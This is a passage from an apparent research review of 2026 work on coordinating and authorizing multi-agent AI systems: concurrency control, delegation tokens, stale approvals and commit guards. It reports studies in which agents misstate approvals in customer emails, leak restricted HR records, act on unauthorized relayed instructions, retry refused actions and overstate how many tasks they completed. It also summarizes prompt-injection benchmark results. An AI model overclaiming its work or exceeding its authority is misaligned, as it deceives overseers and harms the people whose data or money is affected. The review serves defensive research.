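- **Phantom tool:** an agent plans to use a tool that is gone by the time it acts.
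- **Causal cascade:** an agent builds on another's work, the system cancels that work, and the first agent's results remain.
- **Tool-effect reordering:** effects happen in a different order from the one the agent intended.

Khan defines five levels of protection against these. L0 prevents none of them, L1 prevents stale generation, L2 also prevents cascades, L3 also prevents reordering, and L4 also prevents phantom tools. Khan notes that other orders would be equally valid.

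Snapshot isolation protects the data that agents read but not the tools they call. In 700 scripted runs, it eliminated stale generation but left phantom tools in 21.1% of runs. For example, an ordering agent might plan to use a supplier's tool for holding stock, and the supplier might withdraw it while the agent compares prices. The system can check, just before the call, that the tool still exists and has the same definition. Alternatively, it can keep using the version the agent started with, but only if the supplier keeps that version running.

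*BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (2026) raises a similar problem for workflows that resume after a pause. A saved workflow records which step it had reached, but its configuration may change during the pause. Fixing the configuration at the start is enough if the workflow only reads it. Workflows that also change shared memory or take visible actions need a stronger guarantee, which the paper leaves to future work.

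Khan used machine-checked proofs to show that the failure detectors match their formal definitions. Khan also tested protection levels L1 and L2 with live agents. In 120 sessions where a supervisor withdrew a plan, L2 prevented every cascade. The higher levels, L3 and L4, have run only in scripted tests.

The experiments also don't show how common these failures are. In 300 GPT-4o sessions, stale generation occurred in 100%, 35% and 1% of runs across three workloads, but these rates depended mostly on how Khan had designed the workloads. Correcting an outdated value changed the agent's decision anywhere from never to always, depending on the agent's role. But at least one such failure has reached a released product, as Khan reproduced a lost update in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow.

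Snapshot isolation also missed stale generation in 3% of runs of one workload. The system checked only agents that wrote to the shared records, and one agent read a support ticket and passed on its conclusion without writing to them.

### Should concurrency control come first?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritize concurrency control in systems where several agents change shared data. They say that many failures blamed on poor communication are really stale reads and lost updates. As evidence, they cite a study of multi-agent failures that attributed 36.9% of them to misalignment between agents, and they trace this misalignment to outdated or inconsistent data.

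Khan interprets the same study differently. In Khan's view, it mostly describes agents that repeat steps or misunderstand each other, and concurrency failures are largely absent because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for the same data. Rerunning the failed tasks with concurrency control would help settle the disagreement, but neither paper does this.

Yang and colleagues' best evidence comes from *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026). On PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers, a single agent scored 57.2%. Several agents sharing one workspace scored 55.5%, even though a manager had told them not to interfere with each other's work. With separate copies of the files, they scored 63.3% but took about two and a half times as many steps as the single agent. The separate copies were made with Git, which programmers already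 use to work in parallel, so the result is better evidence for isolating agents than for inventing new protocols.

The simplest alternative is to run agents one at a time. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, this was the cheapest and most accurate method, and the company would have given up only CoAgent's 1.4-fold speedup. The loss of speed is much larger when agents rarely conflict. In Khan's tests of S-Bus, 16 agents finished about 18 times faster in parallel.

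Mraz and colleagues used a coding task, removing an outdated feature from the web framework Django, to compare running steps in turn with running some in parallel. Running them in turn produced no errors. The parallel run followed the planned order of tasks and took about 40% less time, but it broke the code. They attribute the failure to orchestrators that track which task follows which, but not what each task reads and writes. A task's "state footprint" is their term for everything it reads or writes, including the agent's own context, the orchestrator's records and outside systems. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes, and the orchestrator should put every such pair in order.

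Given the failed run, the planner found the missing dependencies, and its new plan worked and was 1.23 times as fast as running the agents in turn. But the planner needed a failed run to learn from, because an agent's footprint emerges only as it works. Mraz and colleagues also doubt that serializability suits long agent tasks that start further tasks of their own, whereas Lyu and colleagues make it their goal.

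People can also divide the work beforehand. *ParallelPilot* (2026) found that 11 of 14 participants who ran coding agents in parallel split up their code and tasks to keep the agents apart. The company could give each agent a fixed share of the budget. This would rule out overspending, but money from a cancelled laptop order would sit unused until someone moved it. Dividing up what agents may change doesn't prevent every conflict either, since the repair agent and the trial-copy agent never changed the same thing and the result was still wrong.

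The last alternative is to let agents work on separate copies and merge them later. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends this because conflicts then show up during the merge instead of silently corrupting files. But an ordinary merge compares text, so it can succeed and still leave broken code, for example when one agent deletes an unused function while another starts using it. *Claim Plane* (2026) therefore proposes that agents declare their intended changes before writing, so that software can refuse incompatible plans early.

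The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that if a user tells the agent not to ask again about a command in one copy of a project, that approval usually applies in every other copy too.

Agents can't work on separate copies of a bank balance or a supplier's stock as they can with code. If each agent had its own copy of the $60,000 budget, the overspend would show up only at the merge, after both suppliers had accepted their orders. Yang and colleagues' case is strongest for live systems like these, although a conditional request would be enough for the budget. For code, separate copies and good tests already provide much of the measured benefit, and where tasks conflict heavily, running them one at a time adds little delay.

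## Passing authority from agent to agent, 2026

Running agents in turn stops them from overwriting each other's work, but it doesn't determine how much each one may do. Authority often passes through several agents before one of them acts. In the laptop purchase, suppose the manager authorizes the orchestrator, here an agent, to spend up to $48,000 with one supplier. The orchestrator gives the job to the ordering agent, which has a checkout agent complete the supplier's order form. The checkout agent should be able to spend at most $48,000, once, with that supplier. Whether it can spend more depends on what the agents pass along with the task.

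### Recording a chain and narrowing it

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without having her password. The program presents an access token, a credential that defines what the program may do. A 2020 extension, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), lets the program exchange its token for one suited to the next service. The new token can identify both the user and the program acting for her. If the task is passed on again, the next token can also list the earlier programs, so the checkout agent's token could identify the manager and all three agents.

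This list shows who handled the task, but it doesn't limit what the last agent may do. Under the standard, a service decides on access from the token's main contents and the current actor, and treats the earlier actors as information only. The token's scope, a list of permissions, sets the limits. The server that issues the tokens can narrow the scope at each exchange, but the standard doesn't require it to. If the manager's own token allows purchases of up to $60,000 and every exchange copies that scope, the checkout agent can spend $12,000 more than she approved, even though its token records every earlier actor.

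Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens that their holders can narrow but not widen. The company starts with a secret key K and computes a code from it with a keyed hash H, a function that nobody can feasibly reverse:

s₀ = H(K, identifier)

To add a restriction r₁, such as "total at most $48,000", the orchestrator computes

s₁ = H(s₀, r₁)

and passes on the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. To remove the restriction, the ordering agent would need s₀, which it can't work out from s₁. It can add a restriction of its own in the same way, without contacting the company. When the checkout agent presents the macaroon, a service that knows K recomputes the whole sequence and checks every restriction. But the macaroon doesn't show who added which restriction. Token exchange can record a chain without narrowing it, and a macaroon can narrow one without recording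 it.

### A chain of signed tokens

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, combine the two. Their prototype, AgentCap, sits between agents and their tools and requires a capability token for every call. The laptop order would go through four steps:

1. The orchestrator asks to place an order and states its purpose. A policy engine, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, checks that the rules allow this purpose, that the orchestrator holds valid tokens for any earlier steps the order depends on, and that important details don't come only from untrusted text. It then signs a token that names the agent, the action, the resource (the supplier's order system), the session, an expiry time and the number of calls allowed.
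2. The orchestrator creates a narrower token for the ordering agent. The action and resource must stay the same. The number of calls b′ and the expiry time e′ can't exceed the orchestrator's own, and the number of further handoffs d′ must be smaller, so b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.
3. The orchestrator signs the new token. The ordering agent later does the same for the checkout agent.
4. When the checkout agent places the order, a gateway in front of the tool works back from its token to the original. At each handoff, the gateway checks the signature, whether the new token stayed within the limits of the one before, and whether anyone has revoked it. Finally, it checks the policy engine's signature on the original.

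The chain might look like this:

| Token holder | Signed by | Calls | Expires | Further handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Policy engine | 3 | 10:30 | 2 |
| Ordering agent | Orchestrator | 1 | 10:20 | 1 |
| Checkout agent | Ordering agent | 1 | 10:10 | 0 |

If the ordering agent tried to give the checkout agent three calls, the gateway would refuse the order, because the ordering agent's own token allows only one.

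Suppose the company revokes the ordering agent's token. The checkout agent's token hasn't expired and its signature is valid, but the gateway finds the revoked token one step up the chain and refuses the order. The company doesn't need to know which agents further down had received tokens.

AgentCap also revokes tokens automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. A refused request, or a call that the company's software labels abnormal, cuts the score by 30%, and a normal outcome raises it by 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three bad outcomes in a row would lower a new agent's score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses its authority to make changes after the second and all its authority after the third. In the sample banking policy, an agent needs a score of 0.8 to get a token for sending money, so one refusal would bar a new agent from new payments until it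 had accumulated 79 normal outcomes.

In tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session. Checking a three-level chain took about 0.15 milliseconds. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's main results come from benchmarks of prompt injection attacks. On one, AgentDojo, AgentCap cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed also fell by 7 percentage points. In those benchmarks a single agent has the tools, so the evidence on delegation is limited to the nine attempts and the prototype's own software tests.

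### Where the $48,000 limit gets lost

These tokens don't include the $48,000 figure. AgentCap's budget counts calls, and one call can order 40 laptops or 400. Its check on where details come from would help if the policy covered the order total, because the policy engine would then refuse a total that appeared only in untrusted text. But the check ignores the size of the total, so it would also refuse a discounted total of $47,000 if the discount appeared only on an untrusted web page.

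The company could add a spending limit m to each token and require m′ ≤ m at every handoff. The $48,000 limit would then reach the checkout agent, and an order for $56,000 would fail. But if the ordering agent gave tokens to two checkout agents, each could have a $48,000 limit under this rule, and together they could spend $96,000. AgentCap's published rule appears to leave the same gap for calls, since it compares each token with its parent and not with other tokens from the same parent. To close the gap, all the tokens would have to draw on one shared total.

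### Tracing every effect to one approval

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) keeps that kind of shared record. Under this design, messages between agents carry no authority, however many agents handle the task. Agents can only propose actions, and trusted software uses its own records to determine who is asking and what the user approved.

The user signs a list of permitted effects, called the root. When an agent proposes one of them, the system ties the proposal to a transaction. It then reserves one use from the approved quota and issues a capability for it. Just before sending the request, it marks the capability as claimed so that nobody can claim it again. At each of these steps, it checks that the root is still active.

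The main property is that for every protected effect e, there is exactly one successful claim h₃ such that

u ≤ h₁ ≤ c ≤ h₃ ≤ e and req(h₃) = req(e).

Here u is the user's approval, h₁ is the record that ties the proposal to a transaction, c is the capability, and req is the exact request. The sign ≤ means that the item on the right refers back to the one on the left, directly or through other records, and that the system committed it no earlier. The capability must not have expired, and the user's approval must be active when the system authorizes the request. Tong and colleagues give a proof sketch, which relies on five assumptions:

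- Every route to a protected effect passes through AID-Guard or an equivalent check.
- Attackers haven't taken over the software and keys that AID-Guard relies on.
- AID-Guard correctly interprets the requests, the sources of their details and the policy.
- Its central record handles competing changes as if they came one at a time, and its clock is reliable.
- It sends exactly the request it authorized, and the outside service refuses that request if data it depends on has changed.

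The first assumption is probably the hardest for a company to establish. If the checkout agent can open a browser in which the manager is logged in to the supplier's site, it can place an order without going through AID-Guard. Tong and colleagues checked a list of 39 items that could affect the protected routes in their test system. Twenty passed and 19 didn't apply, but the prototype can't detect a route missing from the list.

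The manager would approve one order for 40 laptops at $1,200 each, or $48,000 in total, from a named supplier. If the checkout agent proposed a $56,000 order, it wouldn't match her approval. A second $48,000 order would fail because the approval can be used only once.

The person who approved the order can revoke her approval until the system records that it is sending the order. If she is a second too late, the order goes ahead, and she has to pay the supplier $500 to cancel it. If the supplier's reply gets lost, the reservation stays in place. AID-Guard allows a replacement order only once it has proof that the first order had no effect and that the supplier will reject that order if it arrives late. Many suppliers may be unable to provide this proof, and a person would then have to find out what happened.

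Tong and colleagues submitted 44 malicious actions directly, as if an attacker had complete control of the agents. AID-Guard blocked them all and allowed 44 matching legitimate actions. But agents completed far fewer ordinary tasks with AID-Guard. Of 48 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 with it and 41 without it, and Qwen3 Max completed 25 with it and 42 without it. Most of the additional failures happened because an agent used an approved tool with details that didn't match the approval. In a separate run, a looser form of approval that allowed up to three calls raised DeepSeek's total from 12 to 22 and Qwen's from 17 to 26.

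The approvals in the main test came from the benchmark's own reference solutions. A manager who has to specify the details before the agents start work might see even more refusals.

### A tentative yes that becomes an approval

AgentCap and AID-Guard control what agents do through tools, but agents also make statements about what people have decided. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note that some of the attacks that got past AgentCap were meant only to change what an agent wrote, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. An ordering agent with a valid token for sending email could promise the supplier the company's next 100 laptop orders without anyone having agreed to it.

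Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, show how agents can make such promises without an attacker. In their simulation, a customer wants an 18% discount on a renewal. A finance manager says in a meeting that, based on the numbers, he is personally inclined to support it. Only a pricing committee can approve the discount, and nobody has asked it to. One agent summarizes the meeting from a transcript that no other agent sees. Others update the customer database and the sales forecast, another drafts an email to the customer, and a sales agent decides whether to send it.

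Ma and colleagues ran this 150 times with ten models. In 38 runs (25%), the customer received an email that misstated whether the committee had approved the discount or whether anyone had submitted the request. The rate ranged from one run in 15 with Grok 4.3 to nine in 15 with DeepSeek V3.2.

The first summaries lost or changed how tentative the manager's support was in 137 of 146 cases, but misstated the decision itself in only three. After the next handoff, the decision recorded in the customer database was wrong in 43 of 150 cases. The database's status field had four options, none of which meant that one manager was leaning towards yes and the committee hadn't considered the request, and its note field held only 200 characters. A summary that didn't say the committee had approved the discount could therefore still leave out what the next agent needed to know.

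Ma and colleagues designed the database and the deadlines to make such errors observable, so the 25% isn't an estimate of how often real companies have this problem. After they repaired the workflow, 3 of 20 new runs with one model still ended in a false email, but 20 runs are too few to show a clear improvement.

### Borrowing another agent's access

A second EAIR simulation tests whether limits on the person asking still apply after one agent passes the request to another. An employee asks an assistant agent a legitimate planning question about a colleague or a project. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it asks a specialist agent in HR, finance or security, which can read the full record. The assistant then relays the specialist's answer to the employee.

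In 70 of 90 runs, the employee received information she had no right to see. In the 30 HR runs, the specialist never revealed a colleague's pay, but the employee learned the colleague's performance rating in 21. The assistant passed on 70 of the 73 restricted answers it received.

The specialist could have used a tool to find out who was asking and what she was allowed to see, but it didn't in any of the 90 runs. The tool was described only as a way to send a question to the agent that had delegated the task, so the models may not have recognised that they could use it to check her identity and permissions. The setup was also deliberately vulnerable, because the assistant didn't pass on the employee's identity and the specialist's instructions favoured complete answers.

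The specialist was a confused deputy, using its own access on behalf of someone who lacked it. A token whose permissions can only narrow as agents pass it on wouldn't prevent this by itself, because the assistant had no access to the record and so none to delegate, and the specialist sent the information back as ordinary text.

Ma and colleagues changed the workflow to pass the employee's verified permissions along with the request. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted information reached her. She got an answer every time, although an answer needed only one expected keyword to count as useful.

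### Chains of one to sixteen agents

A system could also prevent such leaks by refusing every request. *Deny Without Disabling* avoids rewarding this by pairing a forbidden use of information with a permitted one in the same scenario. The two uses can involve the same item under opposite permissions. The score for each pair is

C = (1 − D)A,

where D is 1 if the forbidden use happens and A is 1 if the permitted use is completed. A system that refuses everything has D = 0 and A = 0, so it scores 0. A system that allows everything has D = 1 and A = 1, and also scores 0.

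The researchers used this approach to study chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents. An untrusted message contained a claim about whether an action was allowed. Each agent had to report this claim and state that it was untrusted. It also had to report where it had received the message from, whether it had seen the original, and the message's position in the chain. At the end, the researchers applied both an "allow" and a "deny" policy to the same proposed action.

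When the reporting form specified only the type of value for each field, the agents got the full history right in 202 of 840 chains. When it also explained what each field meant, they got it right in 834. But even with the explanations, at least one agent misreported the claim or its authority in 676 chains. As with token exchange, an accurate record of who had handled the message didn't ensure that the message's limits were clear.

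The figure of 676 includes mistakes by any agent in the chain, even if the final action was correct. In a separate set of 840 chains without the explanations, 132 ended with a correct proposal that misreported the claim's origin or permission, and no agent falsely marked the claim as trusted. In another experiment of 256 runs, telling agents that an action was allowed did not make them more likely to carry it out when the real policy forbade it.

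The researchers then took both jobs away from the agents in the chain. Ordinary software recorded the history, and a separate model received only the trusted policy and the details of the proposed action. The model had to select the action if the policy allowed it and reject it otherwise, and another program checked that choice before anything happened. The researchers tried four models in this role, each on 480 cases with 1, 4 or 16 agents. Every selection followed the policy, and no forbidden action went through. The test didn't measure whether the permitted actions were completed.

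A test in which agents used tools did measure completed tasks. One agent gathered evidence, a second passed on instructions that included an unauthorized action, and a third, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, acted on them. The researchers told the third agent to attempt both the legitimate task and the unauthorized action, because the benchmark's original attacks hadn't produced the unauthorized actions they wanted to study. Without a check before execution, the third agent took the unauthorized action in 21 of 24 scenarios. With the check, it never did, and the number of tasks that met the benchmark's standard rose from 9 to 21. In one scenario, the agent created the same lunch appointment either way, but without the check it also forwarded a private email.

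## Approvals that go out of date before the action, 2026

Even if every agent passes on the manager's limit correctly, the facts behind her approval can change before the checkout agent places the order. Suppose the company buys laptops only from suppliers with a valid security certificate. On Monday the manager sees the certificate and approves the purchase. On Tuesday the issuer finds a fault at the supplier's factory and revokes the certificate. On Wednesday the checkout agent places the order. The approval is genuine, and the supplier, price and quantity match it, but the company's rules no longer allow the purchase.

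An approval becomes stale when something it depends on changes after someone gives it. Programmers call this problem time-of-check to time-of-use, in which software checks a fact, the fact changes, and the software then acts on the earlier result. The usual defence is a commit guard, a check that runs at the moment an effect happens and can block it.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, describes an approval step that can pause a workflow for months or years. Its sample code validates an expense, waits up to seven days for a person to approve it, and then processes it without validating it again. Skipping the second check is harmless in the sample because the code checks only that the amount is above zero. If a developer put a budget check in the same place, the workflow could rely on a balance up to a week old.

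### Why a more careful agent doesn't help

The agent may be unable to see the change. The certificate it reads on Wednesday is the same file the manager saw on Monday. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives an exact condition for when this matters. Let Ω(x) be what the agent sees when the world is in state x, and let C(x) be the set of valid actions in that state. An agent that bases its choice only on Ω(x) can always choose a valid action if and only if, for every group of states that look the same to it, at least one action is valid in all of them.

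If declining to buy always counts as valid, the agent can stay safe by never buying anything. But it can't buy when the certificate is good and decline when it isn't, because the two situations look identical to it. The same limit applies to a commit guard that reads only the certificate file.

Heng tested this with 40 tasks in which teams had changed and restored a shared setting, and a model had to work out which version was current. The model solved all 40 when it could see the last event. When that event was hidden, three different histories looked the same, so a guess would be right a third of the time. Reasoning for longer, taking a majority vote and splitting the work into roles each produced 12 to 17 correct answers, none significantly better than chance. Adding one sentence with the missing fact brought the score back to 40.

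### An unchanged file that no longer counts

A hash doesn't reveal the revocation either. The issuer changed its own records, not the certificate file, so the file's hash is the same on Wednesday as on Monday.

He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, therefore split a document like this into two dependencies. One covers its content, meaning the file has not changed. The other covers its status, meaning the issuer still treats it as the current, valid certificate. The company needs both if it relies on the certificate being valid today. If it only has to show that the supplier held a certificate last year, the content is enough.

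An expiry date can't replace a status check, because an issuer can revoke a certificate months before it expires.

### Holding the facts still

He and Yu call their standard Cognitive Serializability. It extends serializability (the guarantee that concurrent work gives the same result as some one-at-a-time order) from a database to everything an agent relied on. They sort these dependencies into four types, which for the laptops would be:

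- **Data:** the $60,000 balance.
- **Evidence:** the supplier's certificate and its current status.
- **Policy:** the rule that a manager must approve orders of $25,000 or more.
- **Authority:** the manager's approval and her right to give it.

Trusted software passes each fact to the agent and keeps a record that the agent can't edit. The software counts every fact the agent saw as a dependency, because nobody can tell which ones influenced a language model. When the agent proposes an order, the software uses fixed rules to decide how to protect each dependency, then seals the order and the list of dependencies with a hash. At commit, a gate keeps all the dependencies from changing while it checks them and saves the order, then releases them.

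Checking without holding would leave a smaller version of the same gap, because the issuer could revoke the certificate a millisecond after the check. For its own records, the company can use database locks. For facts that another organisation controls, He and Yu allow three methods:

- The issuer reserves the certificate's status for this order until it learns whether the order committed.
- The issuer takes part in a joint commit, like a participant in two-phase commit.
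- The issuer guarantees the certificate for a fixed period, and the company proves that its order will be final within that period, even allowing for clock errors.

If none of these is available, the gate refuses the order.

An issuer that has just found a fault may not want to delay a revocation so that a customer can finish buying laptops. The delay could also be long, because a reservation ends only when the issuer has proof that the order committed or never will. The researchers set up the prototype's issuer servers themselves, so their tests don't show whether real issuers would cooperate.

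The protection also ends once the company's own database has safely stored the order. The message to the supplier goes out afterwards, so the issuer could revoke the certificate before the message arrives.

### Rechecking the reasons or only the result

The strict form of Cognitive Serializability requires that every value the agent saw be unchanged at commit. Like Atomix, it would stop the laptop order if someone had bought $5,000 of chairs in the meantime.

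He and Yu also define a weaker form, Effect-Compatible Cognitive Admission, which requires only that the order be acceptable under the current facts and policy. The $48,000 order would pass, but that doesn't establish that the agent would still choose it. If a cheaper supplier has appeared since the agent compared prices, the order may be permitted but no longer sensible.

The weaker form has to check all the facts together. Suppose the spending limit falls from $60,000 to $55,000, and another agent spends $10,000. Either change alone leaves room for the laptops. With only the lower limit, total spending would be $48,000 against $55,000, and with only the extra purchase, it would be $58,000 against $60,000. With both changes, it would be $58,000 against $55,000. Two separate checks, each using the old value of the other fact, would miss the overspend.

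He and Yu tested a prototype with simulated agents that waited an average of 1.4 seconds before submitting orders, to imitate a model's thinking time. When evidence or policy changed during 20% of transactions, the strict form committed 80.1% of orders and the weaker form 92.8%. The weaker form committed 63.8% of the orders that the strict form refused. That figure depends on how many of the injected changes were harmless, so it could be much higher or lower in a real company. The gate added about 3 milliseconds per commit.

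He and Yu report that neither form let an invalid order through, but their example casts doubt on this. In it, an order for 60 units is added to 45 existing units, and the limit is 80. The theoretical part of the paper correctly treats the total of 105 as over the limit. The results list the same order as valid and report that the weaker form accepted it in every run. Either the results contain a mistake or the prototype accepted orders that broke the limit.

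### Which changes should stop an action?

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often different guards refuse actions that are still safe. Their benchmark, ShiftGuard, covers 16 operations on computer systems, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and giving someone a new role. For each operation, they paired changes that make the action unsafe with similar changes that don't.

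In one pair of cases, an agent is about to put a saved copy of a dataset into use because it has passed validation. Before the agent acts, either someone updates an audit field or the copy fails a new validation. Either change raises the record's version number from 17 to 18, but only the failed validation should stop the agent. A third kind of change adds a note elsewhere without changing the record.

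Zheng and colleagues compared three main guards. A global check blocks the action if anything in the system has changed since the agent read the record. A version check blocks it if that record's version number has changed. A condition check tests whether the stated requirements still hold, regardless of version numbers. For example, it can test that the copy has passed validation and isn't already in use.

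The operations ran on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with each change timed to land at the worst moment. The global check blocked all 1,600 harmless changes, the version check blocked 80% of them, and the condition check blocked none. The table gives the results as shares of each method's 3,520 decisions.

| Method | Unsafe writes | Safe actions blocked | Safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
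| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global check | 0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Version check | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock on the record | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |
| Permission checked in another system, then write | 9.1% | 0% | 74.4% |

("Safely completed" includes cases in which someone else had already made the intended change. The remaining decisions were correct refusals.)

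The condition check's perfect score follows partly from how a harmless change was defined. Zheng and colleagues counted a change as harmless if the stated conditions still held, and the check tests those same conditions. The version check's 80% is likewise the share of harmless changes that touched the same record. The results confirm that the guards work as designed, but their error rates in a real company would depend on that company's mix of changes.

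Locking the record completed the most actions because other writers had to wait until the agent finished. Locking works when a write takes less than a millisecond, but not when a manager takes a day to decide.

The last row is closest to the laptop certificate because another system controls the permission. The unsafe writes in that row happened when the permission was revoked between the check and the write.

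Such bad timing was rare when changes arrived at random. In those tests, unsafe results occurred in at most 0.2% of attempts when the check came just before a separate write, and in at most 0.5% when permission was checked in another system. With no check, unsafe results reached 66.0% in one of the busiest settings. Most of the benefit therefore comes from checking again shortly before the action. Making the check part of the write removes the remaining risk, which matters most for irreversible effects.

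### Who supplies the version number

A version check compares the current version with the one the agent read, so it needs a reliable record of which version that was. Zheng and colleagues tried getting this record either from the model, which wrote the version number into its proposal, or from the runtime (the ordinary software around the model), which recorded the number when it served the data.

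Across 3,456 proposals from three small models, the check allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions when it used the version number supplied by the model, and in none when it used the runtime's. The errors happened when a model that had seen version 17 wrote 18 and a harmful change then moved the record to version 18, so the numbers matched and the check passed.

Phi-4-mini wrote the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals, which led to unsafe writes on 14.7% of its decisions. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always copied the number correctly, and their rates were 1.1% or less. Stronger models would probably also make this mistake rarely, but the runtime already has the right number, so there is little reason to ask a model for it.

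The models put 87% of proposals in the highest confidence band, and their stated confidence predicted unsafe actions about as well as chance, as Heng's theorem would suggest for changes the models couldn't see.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A condition check protects only against problems that someone thought of. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't cover:

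- An approval expired before the agent used it to give someone a role.
- Another program started using a file that the agent was about to delete.
- The agent added workers to a job after the quota had run out.
- The agent put an older dataset into use after a newer one.
- Two replacements of the same credential overlapped.

The condition check let all five through in every trial. The expired approval is the clearest example of a stale approval, and the check let it through because the stated condition required an approval to exist but did not rule out an expired one.

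The version and global checks caught three of the five hazards, because those three changed the record that the agent was acting on. They missed the file that had come into use and the exhausted quota, because both hazards changed other tables. A version check can therefore catch changes that nobody wrote a condition for, but only in the records whose versions it tracks.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to fix the file deletion by adding a condition that nothing else uses the file. This worked if the other program had finished registering its use. If the registration and the deletion overlapped, the deletion still went through in all 100 trials, because the database had checked for other uses before the registration was final. The fix worked reliably only after they made both programs take the same lock first. The median time for a deletion rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

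The overhead was small because the same people controlled both programs. For the laptop certificate, the company would need the issuer to follow its locking rules too. He and Yu's method requires the same cooperation.

### What the agent does after a refusal

An agent whose action is refused may try again. Zheng and colleagues tested this after 1,839 refusals in which no retry could be safe. When the refusal notice mentioned only that the version had changed and the agent got a possibly outdated copy of the data, it retried 48.2% of the time. The retry rate fell to 26.6% with current data, to 5.2% if the notice also explained that a requirement had failed, and to 1.6% if the notice named the requirement.

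If the checkout agent reads the revoked certificate's new record and then submits the same order, a version check alone would let the order through because the version is current. A condition check would still refuse it.

### When the approved file stays the same

The certificate file stayed the same while its status changed. An approved file can also stay the same while files it relies on change. For example, the manager might approve an order form that refers to the company's standard laptop specification, and someone might then edit the specification to halve the memory. The form would be unchanged, but the company would receive different laptops.

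Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studied how approvals go out of date in software projects. A reviewer often approves a short file that starts a deployment, while other files determine what the deployment creates and who gets access to it. Hossen calls all the project files that a run is configured to read its authority set. An approval has authority-set integrity if it covers every file in that set. It is exact if it covers no other files, so unrelated edits don't cancel it.

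Software hashes each file in the approved set, then hashes the sorted list of file names and hashes. If the final hash has changed since approval when checked just before the run, the approval no longer applies.

Hossen examined 5,251 commits (saved sets of changes) in 20 public projects. Of the 542 that changed a file in the authority set, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged, so a check on that file alone would miss them. None involved an attack. One project accounted for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen chose projects in which the approved file relies on others, so the figure doesn't apply to software projects in general.

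A changed file may be harmless, but it can also have serious consequences. In a local copy of one project, Hossen changed one line in a settings file, which reduced the number of people required to approve high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved policy file still passed because that file hadn't changed, but the check on the authority set correctly failed.

The harder problem is identifying which files belong in the set. Hossen asked two programming agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, to produce the combined hash. In 62 runs, they computed it correctly 61 times and covered all the necessary files 59 times. But in 16 runs on the same deployment, they chose five different sets of files. Two of those runs left out all 42 files that describe what the deployment creates, and nothing in the records distinguished them from the complete runs. Hossen therefore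 recommends that ordinary software compute the hash and take the list of files from a source it can check, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs.

### Finding everything that relied on a fact

A commit guard checks one action at the moment it happens. If the issuer revokes the certificate on Thursday, after the order has gone through, the guard has already run. The company would still want to know that the order, the warehouse email and the installation booking all depend on that certificate.

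Software can find out-of-date approvals with a dependency graph that links steps to each other, as SagaLLM does, and to the facts behind each decision. When a fact changes, the software marks everything that relied on it as out of date and leaves the rest alone.

Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, tested this on a simulated process for approving a new vendor. An agent had completed six tasks when a new privacy policy changed the evidence that one of them required. Salas's system, Matrix, followed links that Salas had written in advance and repeated only that task. A comparison system without links repeated all six to be safe. Over three runs, Matrix redid 3 tasks and the comparison system redid 18, and both complied with the new policy. The saving came entirely from the links. Both systems received notice of the change, so the test didn't measure whether they could detect it.

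Relying on an incomplete dependency graph is more dangerous than repeating all the work, because the software would treat some invalid work as valid. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by distinguishing "stale" results from "unknown" ones. Its system, SpecHarness, records the version of each file, input and test that a result relied on. A result becomes stale if any of those versions has changed, and unknown if the system lacks the information to tell. In both cases, the agent can't finish the task until a new check succeeds. This handles recorded dependencies whose versions are missing, but not dependencies that nobody recorded.

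SpecHarness doesn't rely on the agent's claim that the work is finished. Across seven models and 87 tasks, Li and colleagues found that the share of tasks agents claimed to have completed was 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points higher than the share that passed the official tests. These were mostly failures to do the work properly, rather than results that had gone out of date, but they suggest that an agent's claim to have rechecked something also needs independent evidence.

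Heng's system, like S-Bus, records which version of shared information each agent last read and blocks actions based on an outdated version. For example, if one agent prices the steel for a beam and another agent then lengthens the beam, the system blocks the steel order.

The system also watches for changes after an action is final. In simulated customer service tasks for a phone company, Heng silently undid a change that the agent had already made. Agents protected only by a policy check at each call scored 0.07 out of 1 because they believed the job was done. With Heng's system, which sent the agents a notice, they redid the change in all 15 runs and scored 1.00. The agents already knew how to repair the change, so the improvement came from noticing that it had been undone.

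### When to ask the manager again

Software can recheck a condition in milliseconds, but a manager may take a day to answer. The time needed to keep approvals up to date therefore depends mainly on how often a person has to review them again.

Hossen's figures suggest roughly how often people would need to renew standing approvals, which let an agent repeat an action without asking each time. For every 1,000 commits, an approval tied only to the approved file would require about 47 new decisions, and one covering the whole authority set would require about 103. An approval tied to a complete snapshot of the project would require 1,000, because any edit would end it. The rate for authority sets ranged from 2% of commits in projects where the approved file was a decision policy to 47% in those that reused small automation scripts. Hossen counted every edit, including corrections to comments,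 and didn't measure how many would have changed a reviewer's decision.

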